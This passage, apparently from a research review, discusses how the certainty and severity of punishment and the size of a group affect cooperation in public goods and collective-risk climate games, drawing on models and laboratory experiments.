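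Catching offenders is expensive because it takes police, inspectors and courts, while a fine costs society almost nothing because the money only changes hands. Becker therefore concludes that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to make the probability of being caught, p, as close to zero as possible and fine the few who are caught heavily.

The conclusion depends on attitudes to risk. People who dislike risk are more afraid of a rare, heavy fine than of a frequent, light one with the same average, which strengthens the case for heavy fines. For people who like risk, a higher chance of punishment is a stronger deterrent than a proportionally larger fine. Becker noted that judges widely believed certainty mattered more than severity, and that if they were right, offenders must like risk.

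In the climate game, a fine can take no more than the player has. Even with a fine of all 20 units, the risk of being fined would have to be about 5 percent to make contributing pay in the first round, and higher in later rounds, when players have less to lose. Becker's near-zero probability of punishment would therefore be too low, but a larger fine could have made the required risk much lower than the 31 percent needed with the actual fine.

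Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, tested the role of risk attitudes. The study first used lottery choices to measure how 139 people at the University of Queensland, most of them students, felt about risk. About 83 percent disliked it, 13 percent were neutral and 4 percent liked it. Each person then decided, over 30 periods, whether to pay to comply with a regulation or to risk an inspection and a fine. Raising the fine increased compliance more than an equivalent rise in the chance of inspection, as the theory predicts for people who dislike risk. Friesen contrasts this with studies of crime statistics, in which the chance of punishment usually matters more, and describes an earlier price-fixing experiment in which students responded more to the fine and prisoners more to the chance of detection.

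This makes the Wenzhou results harder to explain. A player who disliked risk should have started contributing at a punishment risk below 31 percent, because contributing costs a certain 1 unit while free riding is a gamble. If the Wenzhou students were like the Australian ones, a taste for gambling probably doesn't explain their free riding at punishment risks of 40 and 60 percent.

### Experiments that separate the two

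In public goods games, several researchers have held the expected fine constant while varying its probability and size. Their results do not match Becker's simplest case, and they do not entirely agree with each other.

In *Using an exogenous mechanism to examine efficient probabilistic punishment*, Qin and Wang (2013) used a fixed rule to punish the lowest contributor in each group. They compared a severe punishment at a 10 percent risk, an intermediate one at 50 percent, and a mild one that was certain. All three had the same expected value, but the intermediate one was significantly more effective than the others. *Deterrence or Punishment* (2026) reports a similar repeated game with a low risk and a high fine, a medium risk and a medium fine, and a high risk and a low fine. All three raised contributions compared with a game without punishment, and the medium combination again worked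 best. Most of the effect came from the threat of a fine, rather than from people changing their behavior after being fined.

Anderson and Stafford (2003), in *Punishment in a Regulatory Setting*, found that contributions rose with the expected cost of punishment, and that the size of the penalty mattered more than its likelihood. When the game was repeated, players contributed less after being punished. They may have thought a second fine was unlikely so soon after the first, or they may have resented the fine.

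In four studies of individual cheating, with 816 students and online participants, frequent inspections with small fines reduced violations more than rare inspections with large fines, even though the expected cost was the same. The advantage was greater when the large fines were rarer, and it disappeared when the chance of inspection was moderate. The researchers link this to people's tendency to give too little weight to rare events when they learn from experience.

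That would explain why the combinations with a 10 percent risk did badly in some of these games. A player who free rides ten times at that risk has a 35 percent chance of never being fined, and may well conclude that the threat is empty. It does not explain why a mild but certain punishment did worse than one with a 50 percent risk, or why Anderson and Stafford found that severity mattered more than probability. The safest reading is that very rare fines lose their effect in repeated games, and very small ones may not deter people even when they are certain.

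The Wenzhou sessions cannot help settle this because the fine was always 3 units. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 made the fine more certain, but it also raised the average fine by a third, to 2.4 units. A 4-unit fine at p = 0.6 would have had the same average. If it had reduced free riding as much as the 3-unit fine at p = 0.8, the students were responding to the average fine. If it had reduced free riding less, they were responding to certainty.

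### When a weak threat is enough

Some experiments vary only the chance that a punishment takes effect. Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, had 96 people in Nottingham play in groups of four for ten rounds. Players could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member, but a ball from a bingo cage decided whether that round's punishments took effect. The chance that they did was 100, 80 or 20 percent, depending on the session.

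After the first round, contributions did not differ significantly between groups where punishment was 80 percent likely to take effect and groups where it was certain. Where it was 20 percent likely, contributions declined from the second round on. Players in those groups tried to punish low contributors more harshly, but too few punishments took effect to make up for the lower probability. Sousa's theoretical threshold, like the break-even risk in Wenzhou, is the net cost of contributing divided by the size of the punishment. In both experiments, groups of four or five did well at 80 percent. Sousa tested nothing between 20 and 80 percent, so we learn little from the result about where the threshold lies.

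*Weak and Strong Formal Institutions in Resolving Social Dilemmas* (Mekvabishvili, 2023) found that a much weaker threat could work. The players, mostly students at Tbilisi State University in Georgia, formed groups of four and received 20 points a round. Each point given to the group returned 0.375 points to the giver, who therefore lost 0.625. A computer inspected each player with a 90 percent chance. If it found that the player had kept any points, it took 2 points for each one kept, with a 90 percent chance in one version and a 10 percent chance in the other. The overall chance of a penalty was therefore 81 percent in the first version and 9 percent in the second.

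Contributing pays in this game when the chance of a penalty exceeds 0.625/2, or 31 percent, the same break-even risk as for a group of five in Wenzhou. At 9 percent, a player interested only in money should have given nothing. Players gave 82 percent of their points, compared with 92 percent under the strong threat. Contributions under the weak threat began to fall after the fourth round, so the gap might have widened in a longer game. The strong version also came from an earlier experiment by the same author, so the two sets of players may have differed in other ways. The high rate of inspection may have influenced players more than the low rate of penalties did.

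Engel (2014), in *Social preferences can make imperfect sanctions work*, also found that central punishment raised contributions even when it was too light to deter anyone interested only in money. Engel attributes this to some people's dislike of profiting at others' expense. They are willing to contribute anyway, and a weak sanction may be enough to keep them contributing.

Weak threats also raised contributions in Wenzhou, but partial success was worth far less there. A group in Georgia that gave 82 percent of its points got 82 percent of the possible benefit, while a Wenzhou group that collected 82 percent of its target still had a one-in-two chance of losing everything, the same as a group that collected nothing.

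## Why one player's contribution matters less in a larger group

The break-even punishment risk of about one third in Wenzhou applies to players who have no chance of being pivotal. A lower risk can be enough for players who might be pivotal, but this advantage can shrink as the group grows, and fines then have to provide more of the incentive to contribute.

The idea goes back to Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". According to *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, one reason is that each person's contribution has less impact as the group grows, which reduces the incentive to contribute. In a game with a fixed target, this impact can be calculated exactly because a contribution matters only when the player is pivotal.

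### The advantage of contributing

In *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, Santos and Pacheco (2011) modelled the simplified climate game in which a group needs K contributors. Each player contributes either a fixed share c of the endowment or nothing, and groups of N people form at random from a large population.

Take one player who is deciding whether to contribute. What happens depends on how many of the other N − 1 members do.

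- If fewer than K − 1 contribute, the group fails either way, and the player's contribution is wasted.
- If K or more contribute, the group succeeds either way, and the contribution is again unnecessary.
- If exactly K − 1 contribute, the player is pivotal. Contributing removes a loss that would otherwise happen with probability r, so it is worth r times the endowment.

The player pays c in all three cases. Measured as a share of the endowment, the expected advantage of contributing is therefore

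r × (chance of being pivotal) − c.

If a share x of the population contributes, the chance of being pivotal is

C(N − 1, K − 1) x^(K − 1) (1 − x)^(N − K),

where C(N − 1, K − 1) is the number of ways to choose K − 1 people from the other N − 1.

Suppose a group of four needs two contributors, and half the population contributes. A player is pivotal if exactly one of the other three contributes, which happens with probability 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. If r is 0.9 and c is 0.1, contributing gains an expected 0.9 × 0.375 = 0.34 of the endowment and costs 0.1, so contributing is better. If 95 percent of the population contributes, the chance of being pivotal falls below 1 percent, and free riding is better. Free riding is also better if only 2 percent contribute, because the group will almost certainly fail anyway.

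### A barrier and a stable mix

In Santos and Pacheco's model, people copy others who are doing better, without calculating any of this. The share of contributors, x, therefore grows when contributors earn more than free riders on average and shrinks when they earn less. Its rate of change is x(1 − x) times the contributors' average advantage.

Contributing earns less than not contributing when almost nobody contributes and when almost everybody does. In between, it may earn more. If it does, there are two rest points, which are shares of contributors at which both choices earn the same and the share does not change.

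A population that starts below the lower rest point ends up with no contributions, while one that starts above it moves to the higher rest point, a stable mix of contributors and free riders. If the share of contributors rises above the stable mix, a single contribution too rarely decides whether the group succeeds, and some players switch to free riding. If the share falls a little below the mix, contributing gives the higher payoff again.

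The chance of being pivotal is highest when x = (K − 1)/(N − 1). If r times this maximum is less than c, there are no rest points between 0 and 1, and contributions die out wherever the population starts.

### What happens as the group grows

The table applies the formula to the five group sizes that Santos and Pacheco simulated. It assumes that each group needs half its members to contribute (K = N/2) and that contributing costs a tenth of the endowment. The last three columns also assume a loss probability of 0.9.

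| Group size (N) | Highest chance of being pivotal | Loss probability needed | Barrier | Stable mix | Groups that succeed at the stable mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.444 | 0.23 | 4% | 78% | 97% |
| 8 | 0.294 | 0.34 | 20% | 68% | 93% |
| 12 | 0.236 | 0.42 | 28% | 64% | 90% |
| 24 | 0.165 | 0.61 | 39% | 57% | 82% |
| 48 | 0.116 | 0.86 | 47% | 51% | 61% |

In a group of four, a player can gain by contributing even if the risk of disaster is fairly small, but in a group of 48, only if disaster is very likely. Beyond 64 members, even a certain loss is not enough to make contributing worthwhile, because a player's highest chance of being pivotal falls below the cost of 0.1.

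One player's contribution is less likely to decide whether a larger group succeeds because the number of other contributors can take more values, which makes any exact number less likely. When half of a group's N members have to contribute, the highest chance that one contribution is decisive is roughly 0.8 divided by the square root of N, so it halves when the group is four times as large.

The barrier and the stable mix also get closer together as groups grow. At a loss probability of 0.9, a population in groups of four reaches the stable mix if it starts with more than 4 percent contributors. In groups of 48, it has to start with 47 percent and settles at 51 percent, so a small drop in contributors would put it below the barrier.

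Santos and Pacheco's model overstates the risk that large groups need to succeed because it simplifies the game by subtracting the full cost c from a contributor's payoff even when the group fails. In the laboratory game, a player in a failed group might have lost that money anyway, so contributing it costs less on average. Under the laboratory rule, the loss probability needed is 0.21 for a group of four and 0.60 for a group of 48. Larger groups still need a higher risk, but the increase is much smaller than in Santos and Pacheco's model.

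### Adding a fine

Santos and Pacheco's model has no punishment. The following extension is calculated here and does not come from their paper. Suppose that free riders pay a fine f, measured as a share of the endowment, with probability p. Free riding then costs an extra pf on average, and the advantage of contributing becomes

r × (chance of being pivotal) + pf − c.

The least punishment risk at which contributing can break even at some mix of contributors and free riders is therefore

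p = (c − r × highest chance of being pivotal) / f,

or zero if that is negative.

Let r be 0.3, so that the danger alone is enough for a group of four but not for the larger groups in the table. Let f be 0.3, which is three times the cost of contributing and the same ratio as in Wenzhou. The last two columns show the rest points when p is 0.25.

| Group size (N) | Least punishment risk | Barrier at p = 0.25 | Stable mix at p = 0.25 |
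|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3% | 82% |
| 8 | 0.04 | 17% | 72% |
| 12 | 0.10 | 25% | 67% |
| 24 | 0.17 | 36% | 60% |
| 48 | 0.22 | 43% | 55% |
| Extremely large | 0.33 | none | none |

Larger groups need more punishment. In a small group, the danger of the group failing gives members most of the incentive they need to contribute, and a fine only has to supply the rest. In a very large group, nobody expects their own contribution to decide whether the group succeeds, so the fine has to supply all of the incentive. The required punishment risk then reaches c/f, or one third.

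At the minimum punishment risk, a fine only creates a mix of contributors and non-contributors at which contributing breaks even. The population still has to reach that mix, and the barrier to reaching it is higher in larger groups. The barrier disappears only when p exceeds c/f, because contributing is then the better choice even if nobody else contributes. That threshold is one third for every group size in the table. The punishment risk a government needs therefore depends on group size only if it can build on existing cooperation.

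The limit depends on the size of the fine. If the fine equalled only the cost of contributing, the minimum punishment risk needed for success would be 0.12 for a group of eight, 0.65 for a group of 48 and close to 1 for an extremely large group. In this model, punishment therefore has to be nearly certain only when the fine is small.

*Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) examines what it costs an institution to promote cooperation in the same collective-risk game.

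### Applying this to the Wenzhou groups

The Wenzhou target was 10 units per member. If each player gives either the fair share in every round or nothing, the group reaches the target only if every member contributes, so K equals N. A player who expects each of the others to contribute with probability x is then pivotal with probability x^(N − 1).

At a loss probability of one half, the payoffs work out simply. If everyone else contributes, a contributor ends with 10 units for certain. A free rider ends with half of 20 units minus half of any fines, so contributing is better by half the fines. If someone else free rides, the group fails whatever this player does. A contributor then expects 5 units, and a free rider expects 10 minus half the fines. Contributing therefore breaks even when

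p = N/(3N + 1) × (1 − x^(N − 1)).

The punishment risk needed is the break-even risk from the fine alone, multiplied by the chance that at least one other member free rides. If a player expects each of the others to contribute with probability 0.9, the risk needed is 3 percent in a pair, 11 percent in a group of five and 20 percent in a group of ten. If that probability is 0.5, the figures are 14, 29 and 32 percent.

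Being pivotal can explain why the required risk differs between a pair and a group of ten in the Wenzhou game, but not how high that risk had to be. The formula never gives a required risk above one third, well below the risk at which the students' behaviour changed. The real game was also more forgiving than this version, because players could give 2 units to make up for someone else.

### When the number of contributors needed stays the same

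The results so far depend on K growing with N. If two contributors were always enough, the highest chance of being pivotal would fall only from 0.444 in a group of four to 0.372 in a group of 48, and would never fall below about 0.368, however large the group. At c = 0.1, the loss probability needed would rise only from 0.23 to 0.27, so no group would need a fine at r = 0.3.

Whether K is fixed or grows with group size depends on the problem. A treaty that takes effect after a set number of countries ratify it has a fixed K. For emissions cuts, a larger group may need more countries to take part to achieve the same proportional reduction. Santos and Pacheco expect most real problems to fall between these two cases. In their simulations, larger groups cooperated less in both cases, but the effect was weaker when K was half the group.

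Nöldeke and Peña (2020) prove in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* that larger groups do worse when K is fixed. In their game, a group gets a benefit if at least K members contribute, and nobody gets a refund if it fails. The result concerns the best equilibrium in which all members contribute with the same probability, which corresponds to the stable mix. As N rises, that probability falls, and so do each member's expected payoff and the group's chance of success.

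Nöldeke and Peña proved that a larger group is less likely to succeed, because each person's willingness to contribute falls by enough to outweigh the extra numbers. If success requires six contributors (K = 6) and contributing costs a fifth of the benefit, groups of up to 22 can sustain some contributions, but nobody contributes in larger groups.

If the cost is low enough, however, the chance of success falls towards a positive limit as the group grows, and the expected number of contributors can rise. Large groups may then spend more in total than small ones and still fail more often.

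The theorem is about the best equilibrium of this kind, not how easily a group reaches it. Peña and Nöldeke (2018), in *Group size effects in social evolution*, proved that when K is fixed, both rest points, the stable mix and the barrier to reaching it, fall as the group grows. The lower stable mix means a smaller share of players contribute, but the lower barrier makes cooperation easier to start, since K contributors are a smaller share of a larger group. This advantage disappears if the group grows so large that neither rest point exists. In one of their examples, where four contributors are needed and the benefit is 2.8 times the cost, groups of five can sustain contributions but groups of six cannot.

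When K is half the group, the barrier rises with group size, as in the tables above. So larger groups have a harder time getting cooperation started if the target grows with them, and an easier time if it stays fixed, provided that contributing still gives a higher payoff than defecting at some mix of contributors and defectors.

### Why a demanding target can help

De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, showed that a group that needs more contributors does not always cooperate less. For a given group size N, a player's highest possible chance of being pivotal is large when the number of contributors needed, K, is small, falls as K approaches half the group, and rises again as K approaches N.

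In a group of ten, the highest possible probability that one player's contribution is decisive is 0.39 when two contributors are needed, 0.26 when five are needed, 0.39 when nine are needed, and 1 when all ten are needed. If contributing costs 30 percent of the benefit, cooperation is possible with a target of two or nine but not with a target of five. The tables are based on a target of half the group, which is close to the worst case for cooperation.

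When every member is needed, the equilibrium in which everyone contributes exists at any group size, but it depends on each player being confident that all the others will contribute. At a loss probability of 0.9 and a cost of 0.1, contributing in a group of ten that needs everyone is worthwhile only if each of the others contributes with a probability of at least 78 percent. In a group of 48, the minimum is 95 percent.

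De Jaegher accepts that the advantage of a high threshold is weak in large groups, because populations become less likely to start above the barrier as group size increases. De Jaegher also agrees with Olson that adding members makes cooperation harder if nothing else changes. A growing group can still do better than before if its target rises even faster than its membership, so that nearly everyone is needed.

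A demanding target therefore makes each member's contribution matter more, but it also makes the agreement more fragile. Such a target would work better for a small group whose members already trust each other than for a large group whose members do not.

### Copying success is different from calculating

Free riders always earn more than contributors in the same group. Santos and Pacheco write that rational players in a single game would therefore free ride, but this doesn't follow. A pivotal player earns more by contributing than by free riding whenever r is greater than c, because the group fails without that player's contribution.

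The distinction matters when people copy the highest earners instead of working out their own best choice. If the whole population is one group, everyone faces the same outcome, and contributors always end up with less than free riders because they have paid c. Imitators will therefore stop contributing, however great the danger. Contributing can spread only if there are several groups, because contributors are then more likely than free riders to be in groups that succeed.

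This adds to the effect of size in simulations with a small population. Santos and Pacheco simulated a population of 50 in groups of up to 48, so their largest groups contained almost everyone. In *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014) found that the perceived risk needed for cooperation rises with the ratio of group size to population size. They concluded that people should tackle a shared problem in many small or medium-sized groups. This advice partly rests on the assumption that people copy others, so it would apply less to governments that calculate the consequences of their own choices.

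Other features of the simulations were more favourable to cooperation. In a population of 50 with groups of six, occasional random changes in behaviour could carry the population over the barrier, so contributors were in the majority most of the time when the risk was high. Santos and Pacheco also tried a network in which some people belonged to many groups and group sizes varied widely. At high risk, this raised the stable share of contributors.

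All these models treat risk and cost as fixed. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the contributor's advantage but lets risk and cost rise when few people contribute and fall when many do. In this model, a population in which nobody contributes, with risk and cost at their highest, is always stable. Depending on where it starts, a population may instead settle at a mix that includes contributors. The feedback makes the starting point more important, but the paper does not examine how it interacts with group size.

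### Do people think about being pivotal?

Players in Wenzhou could not copy successful players, because they saw the group's contributions but not anyone's earnings. If being pivotal affected their choices, they must have had some sense of how likely it was.

People may not be good at working out how much their own contribution matters. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), a study of public goods games in 134 Honduran villages, cites experiments by Calford and Cason in which many participants struggled to reason about what others would do in different cases. In *Expectation Formation in Step-Level Public Good Games* (2001), Offerman, Sonnemans and Schram paid participants in a way that rewarded honest reports of their expectations. Participants' beliefs about other players developed in the same way as their beliefs in a game against nature, which has no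 opponent. *Quantal response models in step-level public good games* (1998) fitted two models to data from a threshold game, and the one in which players naively update their beliefs from experience looked more promising than the one that assumed an equilibrium.

Players can learn from experience and still care about being pivotal. A player could estimate the share of contributors from past rounds and then judge whether one more would make a difference. Bolle and Spiller found similar behavior in repeated threshold games. Players who had just been pivotal were more likely to contribute the next time if the game had a positive frame, and less likely if it had a negative one. They seemed to expect to be pivotal again even though they would be playing with different people, which is a mistake if the groups are formed at random.

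Evidence from voting and charity suggests that people are more likely to act when they believe their action could decide the outcome. In a laboratory election, people who thought their vote was more likely to be decisive were more likely to cast it. But the relationship was looser than the theory predicts, and many people kept overestimating their chances of being decisive after some experience. In a fundraising campaign, organisers put potential donors in groups of ten and promised an extra $50 if enough of them gave. One version of this offer more than doubled the donation rate compared with no matching offer, and a follow-up laboratory study supported the explanation that people give more when they feel their gift is more likely to be decisive.

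If people overestimate their influence, groups will cooperate more than the formula predicts, perhaps especially large groups, where the true chance of affecting the outcome is smallest. This may help explain the finding in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* that groups of up to 100 can provide a public good as well as small groups, even when each contribution has almost no effect. People in those groups may also have contributed for other reasons, such as a sense of fairness.

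The volunteer's dilemma, in which one contributor is enough, can be used to test the theory directly. If volunteering costs a fifth of the benefit, the equilibrium probability that nobody volunteers is 4 percent in a pair, 14 percent in a group of six, and close to 20 percent in very large groups. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer, contrary to the prediction. The researchers could account for this by adding random variation in people's choices to the model.

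Random variation helps a large group when only one volunteer is needed (K = 1), because one person volunteering by chance is enough. When nearly every member is needed, as in Wenzhou, random variation makes large groups more likely to fail, so the larger groups there could have failed more often even if no student ever considered whether their own contribution would decide the outcome.

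## Group size without punishment

An experiment can isolate the effect of group size only if it varies the size, keeps everything else fixed and leaves out fines. Few researchers have done this in a game with a target and a threat of loss. In the best-documented case, larger groups failed more often even though their members gave about as much as members of smaller groups.

### Groups of three, seven and eleven

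For *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), Wang, Jusup and colleagues recruited 351 students at two universities in Kunming, southern China, in late 2017. Their rules were close to those of the 2008 game, with 40 units per player, a fair share of 20 and a loss probability of 0.5. Groups of 3, 7 and 11 therefore had targets of 60, 140 and 220 units. After each round, players saw the group's total and how many units it still needed.

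About half of the groups could also send simple messages. Between rounds, members answered up to five yes-or-no questions on the computer, such as whether they expected to reach the target and whether they wanted the group to give more. They then saw the majority's answer to each question, but not individual answers.

| Group size (N) | Groups without messages | Success rate | Groups with messages | Success rate |
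|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | just over 50% | 10 | over 90% |
| 7 | 8 | just over 30% | 8 | about 60% |
| 11 | 8 | about 10% | 8 | about 20% |

Without messages, these rates correspond to about 6 of 11, 3 of 8 and 1 of 8 groups. If size made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 6 of 11 and 1 of 8 would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time, so the groups without messages are not enough on their own to show whether size matters. Among groups with messages, a gap as large as the one between groups of 3 and groups of 11 would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of all 53 groups together, the best-fitting statistical model included effects of both size and messages.

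Two repeats of the experiment, one with 126 people from northern China and one with 112 people from 33 countries, had nearly the same success rates as the original. Each had about a third as many players as the original, so it could have included only a few groups of 11.

Messages clearly raised the average contribution, but group size had no significant effect on it (p = 0.19). The sample of 53 groups was too small to reveal a modest effect of group size. Still, a large difference in success came with, at most, a fairly small difference in giving.

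### How success can fall when giving does not

Chance can explain part of this pattern, as it could in Wenzhou. Average contributions vary less between large groups than between small ones, so if people typically give slightly too little, a large group is less likely to reach the target by luck.

The table below works this out for the Kunming group sizes using invented numbers. The fair share is 10 units, as in Wenzhou. Players choose independently, and each player's total has a standard deviation of 4 units.

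| Group size (N) | Standard deviation of the group's average | Success rate if players average 9 units | Success rate if players average 11 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 33% | 67% |
| 7 | 1.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 11 | 1.2 | 20% | 80% |

Here, people behave the same way in groups of every size, so group size changes only how much individual differences average out. Larger groups are less likely to succeed when the typical player gives less than the fair share, and more likely to succeed when the typical player gives more. This fits the 2016 result that, when fines were certain, players in groups of ten gave slightly more than the fair share on average and none of those groups failed.

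In Kunming, the success rate fell more steeply than in this illustration, from about 55 percent to about 12 percent. Some of the difference could be luck. If the true success rate for groups of three were 33 percent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance that at least 6 of 11 groups succeeded. But it also matters that real players watch the running total and respond to it, which the illustration leaves out.

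Players can stop giving once the group is safe. The groups of three with messages built up a surplus and then gave less towards the end. Players therefore have little reason to push the average far above the fair share, and without fines, group size should rarely help.

### Giving up

The other response is to give up when the group falls behind. Nearly all the Kunming groups gave too little in the early rounds. Groups of 7 and 11, including those that later succeeded, were usually well short of the required pace at the halfway point, so they needed a joint effort in the last five rounds.

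In groups of every size that failed without messages, players moved from giving 2 units to giving nothing as the game went on. These groups ended further from the target than 95 percent of failed groups of simulated players who chose at random, so bad luck alone is an unlikely explanation. Groups that failed despite having messages kept contributing and usually missed the target by a small amount.

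The shortfall per person was only slightly larger in the larger groups, but the same shortfall per person is harder to make up in a larger group. Suppose a group is 2 units per member behind after five rounds, which is 6 units in a group of three and 22 in a group of 11. A player who gives the maximum of 4 instead of the fair 2 adds 2 extra units a round, or 10 over the rest of the game. If the others give their fair share, one such player can close the gap in the group of three in three rounds. In the group of 11, at least three players have to give the maximum for most of the remaining rounds, and none of them knows whether the others will. Each player's extra contribution is also less likely to decide whether the larger group succeeds, which is another reason not to try.

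Giving up is often sensible, because a near miss leaves players worse off than if nobody had given anything. Groups of 11 that could exchange messages succeeded about 20 percent of the time. If the rest narrowly missed, members could expect about 12 units on average across all these groups, compared with 20 if nobody had given anything. Messages made large groups more likely to succeed, but also increased their losses when they failed.

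Wang and colleagues also used a clustering program to sort players into free riders, who gave 0.77 units a round on average, cooperators, who gave 1.96, and altruists, who gave 2.96. Free riders dominated the failed groups that had no messages. This is partly a result of the method, because the program sorted players by the same contributions that decided whether their group succeeded.

### The bystander explanation

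In their 2021 paper on Wenzhou students, Jiang, Gao and colleagues report that half of the pairs reached the target but none of the groups of 20 did. They argue that the cause is something similar to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

Players in groups of 20 gave nothing in 59.5 percent of their choices and 2 units in only about 14 percent. Players in pairs most often gave the fair share of 1 unit, which they did in 42.4 percent of their choices. Their average contributions imply that they gave nothing about 35 percent of the time and 2 units about 23 percent of the time.

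Two motives could explain this. Players may hold back because they think someone else will probably act, which is the usual bystander effect, or because they think nobody else will and are discouraged. Jiang, Gao and colleagues use "bystander" for both, since they describe bystanders as people who contribute less when others contribute less. Their data contain signs of each motive. Players in groups of 20 gave less than players in pairs even in the early rounds, when they had little reason to be discouraged. Contributions in the groups of 20 then rose towards the middle of the game and dropped sharply in the last two rounds, when the target was out of reach, which looks more like giving up. Telling these motives apart would require asking players what they expected the others to give.

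The paper also includes a computer simulation, in which the failure rate jumps from about 10 percent in groups of five to about 70 percent in groups of seven and reaches 100 percent in groups of about 19. The paper presents the agreement between simulation and experiment as support for its account. But each simulated player follows a fixed plan for all ten rounds and sometimes copies the plan of someone who earned more. These players can't be bystanders because they have no expectations about others and can't respond to them. The simulation therefore suggests that large groups can fail more often without any bystander effect. The simulation also used a loss probability of 0.9 for its comparison of players' choices, while the students faced 0.5.

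### Whether the two Wenzhou papers share data

The 2016 paper's sessions all took place at the same university as the 2021 paper's and within the period the 2021 paper covers, so some games could appear in both papers.

The groups of 20 are new, because Jiang and colleagues had no groups of that size in 2016. Some of the pairs in the 2021 paper may come from the 2016 experiment, but not all of them can, since they gave over a unit more on average than the unfined pairs in the 2016 paper. If the 2016 experiment had 20 unfined pairs and the later paper reused them, the later paper's other 20 pairs would have given about 10 units on average, which is high but possible. It is safer not to count the two sets of pairs as independent evidence.

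The same 80 students may have played both versions of the game in the 2021 paper, which would explain why the number of participants seemed too small. Eighty players are enough for either forty pairs or four groups of 20. The paper does not describe such a design, but if the students did play both versions, and played in pairs first, experience or fatigue could account for part of the drop in giving.

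### Why pairs are different

In Wenzhou, average giving was much lower in larger groups than in pairs. In Kunming, where there were no pairs, it hardly fell between groups of 3 and 11. This suggests that going from two players to several matters more than adding players to a group that already has several.

The likely reason is that only partners in a pair can respond to each other directly. According to *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, with three or more players, anyone who withholds contributions to punish a free rider also hurts the cooperators, and cooperation tends to decline.

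If this is right, pairs should lose their advantage when the game is not repeated. Two experiments with ordinary public goods games allow a rough comparison.

In *Cooperation in Small Groups*, Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) had students in Nottingham play ten rounds in fixed groups, with each token given returning 0.75 tokens to every member. Pairs gave 72 percent of their tokens on average, groups of three 55 percent, groups of four 65 percent and groups of eight 49 percent. Groups of all four sizes started by giving between 71 and 77 percent, but giving declined faster in the larger groups.

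Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, used a similar return of 0.7 but did not tell players the results until the end. Each of 66 students in Arizona played once in a pair, once in a group of four and once in a group of eight, in varying orders. They gave 4.9 of their 20 points in pairs, 6.8 in groups of four and 7.2 in groups of eight. The students also wrote down how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. Just under half of them were conditional cooperators, who give more when others do, and this share was almost the same at every group size. Li and Noussair conclude that people were equally willing to match others at every group size but expected less from a single partner.

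Pairs therefore gave the most when players could respond to each other and the least when they could not. The difference between pairs and larger groups in Wenzhou is probably due in large part to reciprocity, and it is weak evidence of whether a treaty with 50 members would do worse than one with 20.

Nosenzo and colleagues also discuss the "bad apple" hypothesis, that one player who refuses to cooperate can make everyone else stop cooperating. If one person in ten is like this, 27 percent of groups of three and 69 percent of groups of 11 will contain at least one. In the climate game, however, a larger group can more easily make up for a single free rider. If one member gives nothing, the other two in a group of three must each give 50 percent more than the fair share, while the other ten in a group of 11 must each give only 10 percent more. A single free rider should therefore make a large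 group fail only if the others react by giving up.

### Games in which larger groups give as much or more

In many public goods games, increasing group size does not reduce contributions. Nosenzo and colleagues cite a statistical analysis of 27 earlier experiments that found a small positive effect of size on contributions. Shank, Kashima and colleagues (2015), in *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, offer a possible explanation for the conflicting results. When researchers enlarge a group, they can hold constant what each contribution returns to each member or what it returns to the group as a whole, but not both.

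Group size had opposite effects in two online games published in 2015, which differed in whether larger groups could earn more per person. In one, each player had 10 cents, and every cent contributed returned half a cent to each member. If everyone gave everything, each member would leave with 20 cents in a group of four and $2 in a group of 40. People in groups of 40 contributed significantly more than people in groups of four. In the other game, a player could give up 10 cents to create 30 cents, which the other members shared. If everyone cooperated, each member would get 30 cents regardless of group size, and people cooperated less in groups of 11 than in pairs.

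The climate game resembles the game with the fixed 30 cents. In both, a larger group has more people to coordinate, but success is worth no more to each of them.

The experiments in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, with groups of up to 100, show how much a growing benefit can affect contributions. Joachim Weimann and colleagues connected laboratories at four German universities so that large groups could play for ten rounds. The table shows the groups in which each euro contributed returned 4 cents to every member.

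| Group size (N) | What the whole group received per euro given | Average share of money given |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | €1.20 | 10.3% |
| 40 | €1.60 | 15.5% |
| 60 | €2.40 | 20.2% |
| 100 | €4.00 | 22.8% |

People in the larger groups gave more, but their group also gained more from each euro. Groups of eight in which each euro returned 25 cents to every member gave 26.9 percent, which was not significantly different from the groups of 100. Weimann and colleagues think contributions depend on how obvious it is that everyone benefits from cooperating. They measure this by how far the return to each member exceeds 1/N, the return at which a group of N breaks even. In support of this idea, groups of 100 with a return of 2 cents and groups of 20 with a return of 6 cents both exceeded break-even by 1 cent and gave similar amounts, 13.4 and 12.0 percent.

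These results count against the claim that people in large groups stop contributing because each contribution has little effect, but they do not show that large groups can reach a demanding target. Contributions in the table fell to between 4 and 8 percent by the last round, and groups of every size averaged far less than the half of their money that the climate game requires.

The effect of group size also depends on the return to each member. When each token returned only 0.3 tokens to every member, Nosenzo and colleagues found that groups of eight gave 23 percent of their tokens and groups of four gave 11 percent. At that return, a group of four receives only 1.2 tokens in total for each one given, while a group of eight receives 2.4. At a return of 0.75, players gave a lot from the start, so larger groups had little room to improve and more members who could stop cooperating.

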